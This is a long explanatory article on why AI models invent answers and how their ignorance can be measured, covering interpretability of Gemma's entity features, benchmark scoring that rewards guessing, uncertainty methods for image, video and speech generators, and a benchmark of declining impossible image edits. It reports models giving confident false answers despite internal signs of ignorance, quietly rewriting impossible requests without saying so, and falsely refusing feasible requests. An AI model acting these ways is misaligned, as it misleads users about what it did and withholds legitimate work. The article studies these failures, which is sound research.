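Here $f^{\text{unknown}}$ and $f^{\text{known}}$ are the shares of unknown and known entities that activate the feature. One feature responded to unknown entities of all four types, and another to known ones. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the movie "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, so the model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones well before it produces an answer.

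The labels are imperfect because a model can guess a fact correctly or know an entity without knowing the facts the researchers asked about. As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

To find out whether the features affect behavior, the researchers changed them artificially. If $x$ is the internal state and $d$ is a feature's direction, they replaced $x$ with

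$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They asked the chat version of the smaller model, with two billion parameters, 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost every time. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to this feature, refusals dropped sharply.

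Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent an answer. Without intervention, it declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it gave false details when the feature was strengthened. Across all the questions, though, strengthening the feature reduced refusals only slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger that the "unknown" feature supports refusal than that the "known" feature is enough to cause invention. The effects were also weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models are small by current standards.

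Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" feature makes certain components of the model, called attention heads, attend less to the name, even when the model knows the entity. These heads carry facts from the position of the name to the position of the answer, so turning the feature up interferes with recall as well as encouraging refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. On this account, a model can decline without detecting its own ignorance, because it declines unless something looks familiar. Errors occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model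 has no fact to supply, as might happen with a minor public figure whose name appears often but whose birthplace almost never does.

According to *Seven Mental*, a set of notes on the paper, Anthropic tested its findings by suppressing and injecting features, but the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. The pathway is probably real, but it may not account for most of the model's invented answers.

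Familiarity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The forum post extends the work on Gemma to other languages and finds that, in Arabic, the model treats the Eiffel Tower as familiar but confidently places it in Dubai. For mistakes of this kind, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a separate signal of uncertainty about the answer. Among the questions the chat model answered, they found a feature that differed between right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in a sentence about the cause of a fire.

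Internal signals like these don't always reach the output. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models internally distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

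### Why guessing pays

A model may answer even when it has some indication that it lacks an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part argument that this happens because of how developers train and grade models.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues treat invention as a classification error, because a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will produce some false ones. For example, an obscure person's true birthday looks no different from any other date, so a model that never learned it cannot rule out the other 364.

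The other part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer, like a student in an exam scored this way, can gain points by guessing and can't lose any. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one declines the remaining 40 while the second guesses and gets a tenth of them right, the first scores 60 and the second scores 64.

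| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

Under the usual scoring, the guesser ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. More generally, if each error costs $\lambda$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

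Guessing scores better on average than the zero for declining only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, and argue that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough.

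*AbstentionBench* offers some indirect support. It tested 20 leading models of early-to-mid 2025 on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, and found that making models larger helped little. Further training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training targeted. This is likely because such training rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so declining earns no reward. The result doesn't establish this, because reasoning training also changes other things, such as answer length.

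However, a penalty for wrong answers changes how confident a model should be before it answers, not how accurately it estimates its chance of being right. A model that puts its chance at 80% when the true figure is 10% will guess whether the penalty is one point or three. Gemma's tendency to claim familiarity with unknown entities suggests that such overconfidence is a real problem, at least in small models.

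Developers also don't have to train on the scoring rules of public leaderboards, and can reward a model for declining to answer regardless of how benchmarks score it. Models from competing companies guess at different rates, which we wouldn't expect if leaderboards determined their behavior.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proves that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. A system that answered from a list of verified facts and declined everything else would invent nothing, but it would predict text poorly. Reducing invention may therefore require training that moves the model away from pure prediction. Better scoring can encourage that change but cannot produce it alone.

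### How often do current models guess?

*AbstentionBench* is now more than a year old, and most of its questions test something other than missing knowledge, such as false premises, vague wording or questions whose answers nobody knows. These resemble impossible image requests, because even a perfectly informed model should not give a direct answer. A better comparison for the Osaka mascot is a question with a correct answer that the model never learned.

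AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent benchmarking firm, launched in November 2025, asks factual questions of this type. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the one-point penalty from the table above. The firm separately reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

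$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

A model that always guesses has a rate close to 100%, and one that declines whenever it would have been wrong has a rate of 0%. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate somewhat understates how often a model guesses.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because it got more questions right. In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Another version had a rate of 22%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 25%, so evidently not every advanced language model has to guess often.

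A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If such a model answered five questions in a hundred correctly, got one wrong and declined the rest, its rate would be about 1% and its main score would be 4.

By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions on the same leaderboard correctly and had a main score of 43, one point behind the leader. The difference between those two figures implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 17% for the best version of Grok 4.20 in the spring. A user would get more correct answers from this model than from almost any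 other, but the fact that it gave an answer would be only weak evidence that the answer was right.

### What an image generator is missing

"I don't know" uses the same vocabulary as any other answer, so a language model can assign it a probability just as it does "Chicago" or "1984". Without changing how the model works, developers can make this answer more likely by adding training examples in which the right response to an unfamiliar name is to decline. In its Gemma 2 report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, Google states that including data that encourages refusals improved the model's factual accuracy scores. Meta's developers documented similar training for Llama 3.1.

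This training seems to build on something the model already has. Ferrando and colleagues found the entity features in the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training gave an existing signal a new use. Ordinary text probably helps too, since people often write that a cause is unknown or that they don't recognize a name.

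A bare image generator has neither advantage. No picture means "I don't know what a kodkod looks like", and people rarely publish pictures to show that they don't know what an animal looks like. A music generator has the same problem with sound. A speech generator is slightly different, because it could say aloud that it isn't sure how to read 東海林. But developers train it to read the text it receives, using recordings of people reading text aloud, so it has no examples of readers saying they are unsure.

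Image generators that encode prompts with a language model might inherit its signal for whether a name is familiar. That signal could be useful for a name like "Shelan Creswell", which no part of the system was trained on. It would be misleading if only the language model had learned a name like Myaku-Myaku, because it would mark the name as known while the generator drew some other creature.

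## Can a generator's ignorance be measured in images, video and sound?

A generator that never learned the word "kodkod" may draw an ocelot instead, and it has no way to flag the substitution. Researchers have therefore tried to measure this ignorance from a generator's outputs or from the intermediate values it computes. An ideal score would be high when the generator lacks a requested concept and low otherwise. When the score is high, a system could decline the request, look up the concept or warn the user.

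Researchers usually test a score by comparing requests the generator is expected to handle well with requests it is expected to handle badly. They often report the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar request gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A result well below 50% means familiar requests tend to get higher scores, the opposite of what is intended.

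### Comparing two images from the same prompt

The simplest approach is to generate two pictures from the same prompt and compare them. If the generator has learned what something looks like, the pictures should presumably be similar, and if it has not, they should differ. Franchi and colleagues tested this idea with two measures. One is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The other is LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people.

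Pixel differences are a poor measure of differences in meaning. Franchi and colleagues note that swapping the black and white stripes on a zebra produces a large pixel difference, but the picture still shows a zebra. Two good pictures of an apple can differ just as much if the table is brown in one and white in the other. If a generator draws nearly the same ocelot twice for "kodkod", the pixel difference is small even though both pictures are wrong.

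The researchers used 20,000 detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs as familiar prompts. For unfamiliar prompts, they had a vision-language model describe satellite images, microscope images and textures, which are rare in the LAION-5B collection. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SDXS and PixArt-Σ. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Method | Microscope | Satellite | Texture |
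|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, pixel difference | 47% | 39% | 52% |
| Two images, LPIPS | 24% | 41% | 32% |
| One image, re-noised, pixel difference | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| Caption compared with prompt (PUNC) | 91% | 89% | 57% |

The third method adds noise to a finished picture, removes the noise and measures how much the picture has changed. It does better than comparing two images but can take about 50 times as much computation as generating one picture. The averages for this method exclude SDXS, which generates pictures in a single step.

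Five of the six average AUROCs for comparing two images are below 50%, so pictures of unfamiliar subjects usually differed less from each other than pictures of familiar ones. This may be because microscope and satellite images are fairly uniform, while everyday scenes have varied backgrounds and layouts. Reversing the score wouldn't fix the problem, because the direction of the difference depends on the subject. With SDXL, the pixel difference had an AUROC of 66% for microscope images and 9% for satellite images.

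A better way of comparing images would solve the zebra problem but not the ocelot problem. If the text encoder places "kodkod" almost exactly where it places "ocelot", the two prompts produce practically the same distribution of pictures. Any score that depends only on the pictures will be about the same for both, so it cannot flag the kodkod without also flagging the ocelot. The main objection to measuring ignorance by disagreement is that a model that consistently substitutes the same wrong concept will appear confident.

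The objection is weaker when a prompt falls between several known concepts, because the pictures may then vary. But guidance suppresses much of this variation, as in the earlier kodkod example.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Franchi and colleagues' own method, PUNC, generates a single picture instead of comparing several. A vision-language model describes the picture, and PUNC measures how similar the description is to the original prompt. Low similarity indicates high uncertainty.

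PUNC also tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Recall* is the share of the prompt that reappears in the caption, and *precision* is the share of the caption that was in the prompt. Franchi and colleagues reason that a generator will leave out a concept it lacks, which lowers recall. A vague prompt forces the generator to add details of its own, which lowers precision.

The researchers tried several ways of comparing the texts. One of the most successful, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps. If this sequence has $L$ words, then

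$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{\text{words in prompt}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{\text{words in caption}}$$

Three invented examples show what this does:

| Prompt | Caption | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | a tabby cat on a windowsill | 100% | 33% |
| a kodkod on a branch | a branch | 40% | 100% |
| a kodkod on a branch | an ocelot on a branch | 60% | 60% |

The split works for the vague request and for the omitted animal. Substitution removes one concept and adds another, which lowers both scores, so PUNC can detect the mismatch but cannot cleanly attribute it to missing knowledge. Substitution is also harder to detect in long prompts. In a 50-word prompt, one wrong animal lowers recall by only two percentage points, which ordinary differences in wording could easily hide.

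BERTScore, another of the measures they used, compares words by their representations in a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms. For the same reason, it may give partial credit for a related but wrong concept. If the language model represents "ocelot" and "kodkod" similarly, substituting one for the other will lower the score only slightly.

PUNC clearly beat the image comparisons for microscope and satellite images but not for textures, where its average was only 57%. Franchi and colleagues suspect that the generators' training data may have included such textures. Some of PUNC's success may also come from how the prompts were written. GPT-4 wrote the familiar prompts and LLaVA-Next wrote the unfamiliar ones, so the two sets may differ in length and style as well as subject.

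PUNC almost certainly scored near-perfectly on vague prompts because they were short. Each was a phrase such as "An image of" followed by the name of an ImageNet class. A long caption of the result will have low precision however well the generator drew the object, because few of the caption's words can match the prompt. On prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, ROUGE-L precision averaged only 34%, compared with 74% for BERTScore.

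### When the captioner lacks the concept too

PUNC's results depend heavily on which model writes the captions. For the table above, the captions came from Molmo, an open vision-language model. When Franchi and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA-Next, the AUROC for microscope images fell from 91% to 69%, and with Llama 3.2 Vision it fell to 47%. The generators stayed the same, so PUNC measures the captioner's abilities as well as the generator's.

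A captioner that has never learned what a kodkod looks like may call an ocelot a kodkod, in which case the wrong picture gets a high score. The risk is greater if the captioner sees the original prompt, as PUNC's formula suggests it does, since it can then repeat the requested name instead of identifying the animal for itself. (Models that judge pictures in benchmarks have the same weakness.)

Franchi and colleagues generated pictures of the G7 leaders and asked Molmo whether the named person was present. When they tested Molmo on a small set of real photographs, it recognized Kishida Fumio only 33% of the time. Yet the reported accuracy for generated pictures of Kishida was 62% for PixArt-Σ and 88% for SDXL. If accuracy here means the share of pictures in which Molmo answered yes, it found Kishida more often in generated pictures than in real ones, and probably accepted some pictures of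 other men. The paper itself uses PixArt-Σ's portrait of Kishida to illustrate a concept the model doesn't know.

The results for Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, are more believable. Molmo recognized her in 73% of real photographs but in only 15% to 28% of generated pictures, depending on the generator. The generators probably lacked her face, or at least drew it badly. This kind of check seems useful as long as the captioner can recognize the concept, but that is often in doubt for rare concepts.

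### Disagreement between experts

*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty inside the generator, before it has finished a picture. The method needs a *mixture of experts*, a model with several alternative versions of some layers. Normally, a router picks some of these experts for each prompt and blends their results. EMoE keeps the results separate and checks whether they agree.

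The main test used a generator assembled from four existing diffusion models, with specialties such as photographs, anime and fantasy art. EMoE works as follows:

1. It gives all four experts the same prompt and the same starting noise.
2. It separates them at the first layer where the text influences the image.
3. It runs each version through the rest of the network and records 81,920 numbers from the middle.
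4. It measures how much these numbers vary between experts after the first denoising step.

If $m_{i,d}$ is number $d$ for expert $i$, and $D$ is 81,920, the score for prompt $y$ is

$$EU(y) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \text{Var}_i(m_{i,d})$$

Using the same noise ensures that the differences come from the experts, not from chance. Computing the score increased the time to generate a picture only from 3.6 to 4.5 seconds, and a system could stop after the first step if the score were too high.

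Berry and colleagues first used 40,000 English captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as prompts. They divided the prompts into four groups by uncertainty and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. The average score fell steadily from 31.58 in the most certain group to 31.22 in the least certain. The trend is statistically clear but very small, which isn't surprising for captions the generator mostly handles well.

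The difference was much larger when they translated 10,000 of the captions into Finnish. The average CLIP score, still measured against the English caption, fell from 31.39 to 16.41, and EMoE distinguished Finnish from English prompts with an AUROC of 74%. DECU, an earlier method that also measures disagreement, reached 57%, and a measure of the router's uncertainty reached 54%. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty had a strong negative correlation with average CLIP score ($r = -0.79$). This correlation uses language averages, so it doesn't show how well the method would sort individual prompts.

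The Finnish pictures matched their prompts far less well than the English ones but scored slightly higher for visual appeal (5.92 against 5.74). Berry and colleagues connect this to Midjourney's default images, which can also look good without matching the request. A filter that removed unattractive pictures would therefore have missed these failures.

Finnish prompts are a reasonable stand-in for unknown words, but almost every word in them is unfamiliar, whereas the experts can still agree on much of a prompt like "a kodkod on a mossy branch at sunset". Of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", which is the same word in English, 47% fell in the most certain quarter. This suggests that one familiar word can lower the score a good deal, even when the rest of the sentence is in a language that the generator handles badly.

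Experts can also agree on the wrong concept. In another test, Berry and colleagues used versions 1.2 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion as the four experts and still found that uncertainty tracked quality. But these versions share their training data and text encoder, so a person too rare for one version to have learned is probably too rare for all of them. Each version might then draw a different person, but they might also all draw the same wrong one. Berry and colleagues acknowledge that the method is uninformative if the experts behave almost identically.

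### Vague prompts and missing knowledge in video

Outputs can also vary because the prompt is vague. Ten videos of "a cat doing something" should differ, even if the model has complete knowledge of cats. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) introduces S-QUBED, a method that tries to separate variation caused by a vague prompt from variation caused by missing knowledge.

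S-QUBED has a language model write ten more detailed versions of the prompt, such as "a cat eating on a couch". If these differ widely in meaning, the original was vague, and the method counts their spread as aleatoric uncertainty. It then generates ten videos from each detailed prompt, converts them to vectors with a video-recognition model and measures how widely those vectors are spread. The average spread is the epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that videos from the same detailed prompt should be alike if the model knows what it is doing. The spread in each case is an entropy, $h$, and the method adds the two:

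$$h(V|\ell) = h(V|Z) + h(Z|\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ is the detailed version and $V$ is the video.

This equation isn't quite right. The right-hand side is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video, which differs from the entropy of the video alone by $h(Z|V,\ell)$, the uncertainty about the detailed prompt that remains after seeing the video. The two parts can still be informative separately. But the second stage doesn't isolate ignorance either, because even a detailed prompt leaves open the camera angle, the furniture and how the cat moves.

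Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on Cosmos-Predict2, an open video model from NVIDIA, with captions from two collections of real videos. They generated about 40,000 videos in total and used CLIP to measure how closely each resembled the real video with the same caption. On Panda-70M, whose captions range from vague to specific, higher total uncertainty went with lower similarity, significant at the 99% level. On VidGen-1M, whose captions are more detailed, the significance level was only 89.9%, below the usual 95% threshold.

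The S-QUBED paper tested its measure of epistemic uncertainty only on prompts with very low aleatoric uncertainty, with significance levels of 98.3% on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M. It did not compare S-QUBED with any other method. Its accuracy measure also favors the hypothesis for vague prompts, because a good video for a prompt like "a cat doing something" will usually look different from the one real video it has to match.

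In one of the paper's examples, a prompt mentioned the logo of "Behind the Gloves", which the model had not learned. Epistemic uncertainty was high, as it should be in such a case. Another prompt asked for "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach, and the model showed Albert Einstein. If all the videos show Albert, uncertainty will appear low despite the substitution.

Mei and colleagues illustrate the theory with a model that has seen only cats and dogs and is asked for a lion. They expect it to produce a large cat in a park in one run and a barking cat in a forest in another. It may do so, but it could also produce much the same large cat every time, and S-QUBED's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be low. Generating a hundred videos per prompt takes a lot of compute and doesn't solve this problem.

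### A confidence map for each frame

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar also worked on a different approach, C3, which trains a model to predict its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies C3 to models that predict what a robot's camera will see. These models take a starting image and a series of arm movements, and generate a video of the result.

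C3 adds a small network, called a probe, that reads the video model's internal features. For each small part of each frame, the probe estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. The researchers know the right answer during training because they have video of what the real robot did. One version of the probe learns by minimizing the Brier score,

$$(q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. This rewards honesty. If a certain kind of region is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.7$. Claiming more or less confidence costs points.

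The resulting map marks doubtful areas in red. In one video, the model invented a carrot in the robot's gripper, and the map highlighted the carrot while leaving much of the scene unmarked. For a picture of a kodkod on a branch, a map like this could in principle mark the animal and leave the branch unmarked, which a single score for the whole picture cannot do.

Mei and colleagues tested C3 on two collections of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. On DROID, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points. They also recorded 50 new runs in a toy kitchen with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The method guarantees good calibration only for conditions like those in training, but the gap on these runs was still only about 10 points.

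A probe that gave every region the average accuracy would have almost no gap but would be useless for finding errors. The correlation between confidence and error is more informative, and it was modest: −0.37 on Bridge for a version with a fixed error limit, −0.17 for the more flexible version, and −0.15 on DROID. In a separate comparison, C3's correlation was −0.36. Generating several videos and measuring their disagreement did slightly better, at 0.42, but took more computation. The signs differ because C3 measures confidence, while disagreement measures uncertainty.

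That doesn't refute the objection about stable neighbors, because the robot model never receives the name of something it hasn't learned. It has to predict how objects will move, and when its prediction is uncertain, different runs may well differ. A probe has an advantage for named concepts, since it can learn that certain internal states go with errors even if the outputs always agree. But it needs examples of those errors, and a developer who had correct pictures of enough rare concepts to train the probe could also use them to train the generator.

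### Uncertainty in speech tokens

Speech generators that predict tokens offer a more direct measure, the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that they assign to the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99–1 choice has one of 0.06. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) averaged entropy over all the tokens in an utterance to see whether uncertain speech was also inaccurate.

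Researchers gave CosyVoice 2, an open speech generator, 200 difficult Chinese texts from a benchmark that includes tongue twisters, repeated phrases and commonly mispronounced characters. They transcribed the results with a speech recognizer and calculated the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the text. Entropy had a correlation of 0.64 with the error rate, so it accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in errors. Some of the rest may come from mistakes by the speech recognizer.

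Liu and colleagues then examined individual mistakes, some of them by ear. Entropy rose sharply when the model mispronounced a character and stayed high when the speech became nonsense. It was a less reliable sign of repeated phrases, sometimes falling while the model said a phrase too many times. It showed no consistent pattern for misplaced pauses.

The main objection applies here too, because low entropy means that the model strongly favors one output, which may be wrong. A system that has learned only one reading of the surname 東海林, for example, may assign high probability to the tokens for Tōkairin when the person's name is Shōji. The difficult texts in the experiment don't test this well, because tongue twisters mostly combine sounds the model has already learned.

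Training can also change how entropy relates to errors. Liu and colleagues then trained CosyVoice 2 to favor sequences to which it already assigned high probability. Under plain random sampling, this cut the error rate on the difficult texts from 13.7% to 6.5% and reduced entropy by about 60%. Because entropy fell overall, a warning threshold chosen before the training would probably have missed many of the remaining errors.

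### Confident invention about audio

The best direct evidence that repeated sampling fails to detect consistent errors comes from a different task, in which a model gives text answers to questions about a recording. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio questions that the recordings did not answer. These questions are closer to impossible requests than to missing concepts, because even a perfect listener would have to decline them. They are still relevant because the model can confidently make up an answer.

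The main test had 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people, and 235 of the questions had no answer in the recording. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how spread out the responses are across the groups. It predicted which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway with an AUROC of 51%, no better than chance.

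Nesterenko and colleagues report that the model kept giving the same made-up answer, which would explain why semantic entropy failed. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten responses received the same verdict. This figure alone doesn't prove repetition, because ten different inventions would also share a verdict.

A probe that reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer worked better. A simple linear formula, applied to a middle layer's state at the end of the prompt, predicted the same failures with an AUROC of 77%. States at the audio positions were of no use. The model apparently carries some information about the coming failure that doesn't show in its answers, much like the Gemma models, which have an internal signal for unfamiliar names.

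The 77% is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from 16 combinations of layers and ways of summarizing them. The 95% interval is also wide, from 67% to 86%, because the model avoided answering only about 25 of the unanswerable questions. But even its lower end is above the upper end of the interval for semantic entropy (60%). A similar probe might work on the text encoder of an image generator, but this would need testing, and the probe could only detect gaps that leave some trace in the encoder.

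Asking the model to decline helped less than an early test suggested. In that test, which used 100 questions about synthesized speech, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable ones. Telling it that it could say it didn't know cut this to 17.5%, but it then refused 61.7% of the answerable ones. A two-step system, which transcribed the recording and passed the text to a language model, seemed to solve the problem, inventing answers to only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refusing 6.7% of the answerable ones.

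This advantage disappeared on recordings of human readers. With the same permission to decline, Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions and the two-step system answered 67.7%. To find out why, the researchers compared synthesized and human readings of the same passages on 214 questions. The two-step system's rate of invented answers rose from 11.1% with synthesized speech to 65.9% with human speech, which was much harder to transcribe, while Qwen2-Audio's rate did not change significantly.

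### Did the generators actually lack the concepts?

The choice of test material could mislead us in the same way about measures of a generator's ignorance. Most tests used unusual, vague or difficult requests, which the researchers assumed the generator knew less about.

| Method | What counted as unfamiliar | Evidence that the generator lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| PUNC | Satellite, microscope and texture images | Rare in a common training collection |
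| PUNC, yes/no version | Named politicians | The captioner's own answers |
| EMoE | Finnish and other languages | Much worse pictures than in English |
| S-QUBED | Captions of real videos | One logo, judged by its appearance |
| C3 | New objects, lighting and gripper attachments | Conditions unlike those in the training data |
| Token entropy | Difficult texts | None |

C3 has the firmest evidence because the researchers created conditions that differed from the robot's training data, but none involved a named concept. The test with politicians is closest to the problem of the Osaka mascot, but its evidence depends on a captioner that couldn't reliably recognize all of them. EMoE's Finnish prompts name things that the same generator can draw when prompted in English, so the generator lacks the Finnish words rather than the concepts.

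Concept erasure would allow a cleaner test. Kumari and colleagues altered a model so that it could no longer draw Grumpy Cat, and a good measure of ignorance should be higher for the altered model than for the original when both get the same prompt. Disagreement between pictures would probably not rise, because the altered model has learned to treat "Grumpy Cat" the same as "cat". PUNC's score might rise, provided the captioner can tell Grumpy Cat from other cats.

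## Can an image generator be trained to decline?

Measuring whether a generator lacks a concept can prevent a substitution only if the system also acts on the result, for example by declining the request. Shi and colleagues have come closest to training this behavior. They trained a unified multimodal model to decline impossible edits, such as drying out the third pond in a picture that has only one, but their work doesn't address missing concepts.

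This is *visual abstention*, a refusal in words with no image. To decide which requests call for it, they treat each request as a set of constraints $C_1, \ldots, C_m$, such as making the requested change and leaving the rest of the picture alone. For an input picture $x$ and an instruction $u$, the valid results are

$$\mathcal{Y}(x,u) = \{\,y' : C_i(x,u,y') = 1 \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

and the request is infeasible if this set is empty. In one example, the user wants a coating on the rear spoiler of a car that has no spoiler. A model could add a spoiler and coat that, but this would change the shape of the car, which the edit has to leave alone. The formula has no term for the model, so a request counts as feasible even if no existing model can carry it out.

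### Pairs of possible and impossible edits

Shi and colleagues' benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, has 1,050 pairs of requests, 150 in each of seven categories. Six categories cover edits to everyday scenes, involving materials, poses, motion, the arrangement of objects, and the effects of time or of a medium such as water. For these, the researchers took a picture and a feasible instruction from an existing benchmark and added an infeasible instruction for the same picture. Two AI models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3, proposed the infeasible instructions, and the researchers kept only those that both models judged impossible.

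The seventh category is mazes. Each solvable maze has exactly one path, and its unsolvable version is the same maze with one cell of that path turned into a wall. A search program confirms that no route remains. Three people then reviewed all the selected requests and replaced four.

The pairs make it harder for a model to score well without checking whether the request is possible. If all the impossible requests came with strange pictures, for example, a model could learn to refuse whenever a picture looked strange. The maze pairs block such shortcuts best, because the two pictures in a pair have the same instruction and differ in a single cell.

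The everyday pairs are weaker because the two instructions in each pair differ and come from different writers. Several of the published infeasible examples contain a phrase like "the second wine glass from the right". If such phrases are less common in the feasible instructions, a model could learn to refuse any instruction that contains one. Testing a classifier on the instructions alone would show how well their wording predicts feasibility, but the paper doesn't report this test.

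### How eight models responded

Shi and colleagues tested eight openly available unified models. Kimi-K3 also served as the judge, assessing whether a model's written reasoning concluded that the request was impossible and whether the edited picture was correct. On samples of 200 responses, it agreed with the majority of three people on 98.5% of the refusals and 97.0% of the edits. Some of the tested models always produce a picture, so the researchers counted a refusal in the text even if a picture followed.

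They also ran every request a second time with a reminder telling the model to say so if no solution exists. The table shows both sets of results. False refusals are feasible requests that the model called impossible.

| Model | Feasible edits completed | Infeasible requests refused | Edits completed with reminder | Infeasible refused with reminder | False refusals with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
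| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0% | 0.5% | 63.9% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| UniReason | 52.8% | 0.1% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| BAGEL | 36.8% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-U | 32.0% | 0.2% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 57.5% | 35.6% |

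Without the reminder, no model refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, solved about half of the solvable mazes but refused none of the unsolvable ones. Evidently, a model can be good at a task and still fail to notice when it is impossible.

The study included no commercial image generators, some of which do decline in words. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image returned no image for 39 of 720 prompts in one test. Three newer Gemini models returned no image for one to three prompts each, and the GPT models always returned one. The models that refused typically called the prompt contradictory or too complex. Every prompt had a valid solution, so these refusals were all mistakes, and the test doesn't show whether any of these systems would have declined an impossible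 prompt.

### Quietly changing the request

To find out why the open models went ahead, Shi and colleagues had two annotators read the reasoning of five of them on all 1,050 impossible requests. The annotators sorted the responses into four patterns, which look like this for "the third pond from the left":

- *Refusal*: the reasoning concludes that there is no third pond, so no valid edit exists.
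- *Acknowledge then comply*: the reasoning notes that the third pond is missing but plans an edit anyway, often by adding the missing ponds first.
- *Premise rewriting*: the reasoning turns the request into one the model can complete, such as drying the only pond, without mentioning the change.
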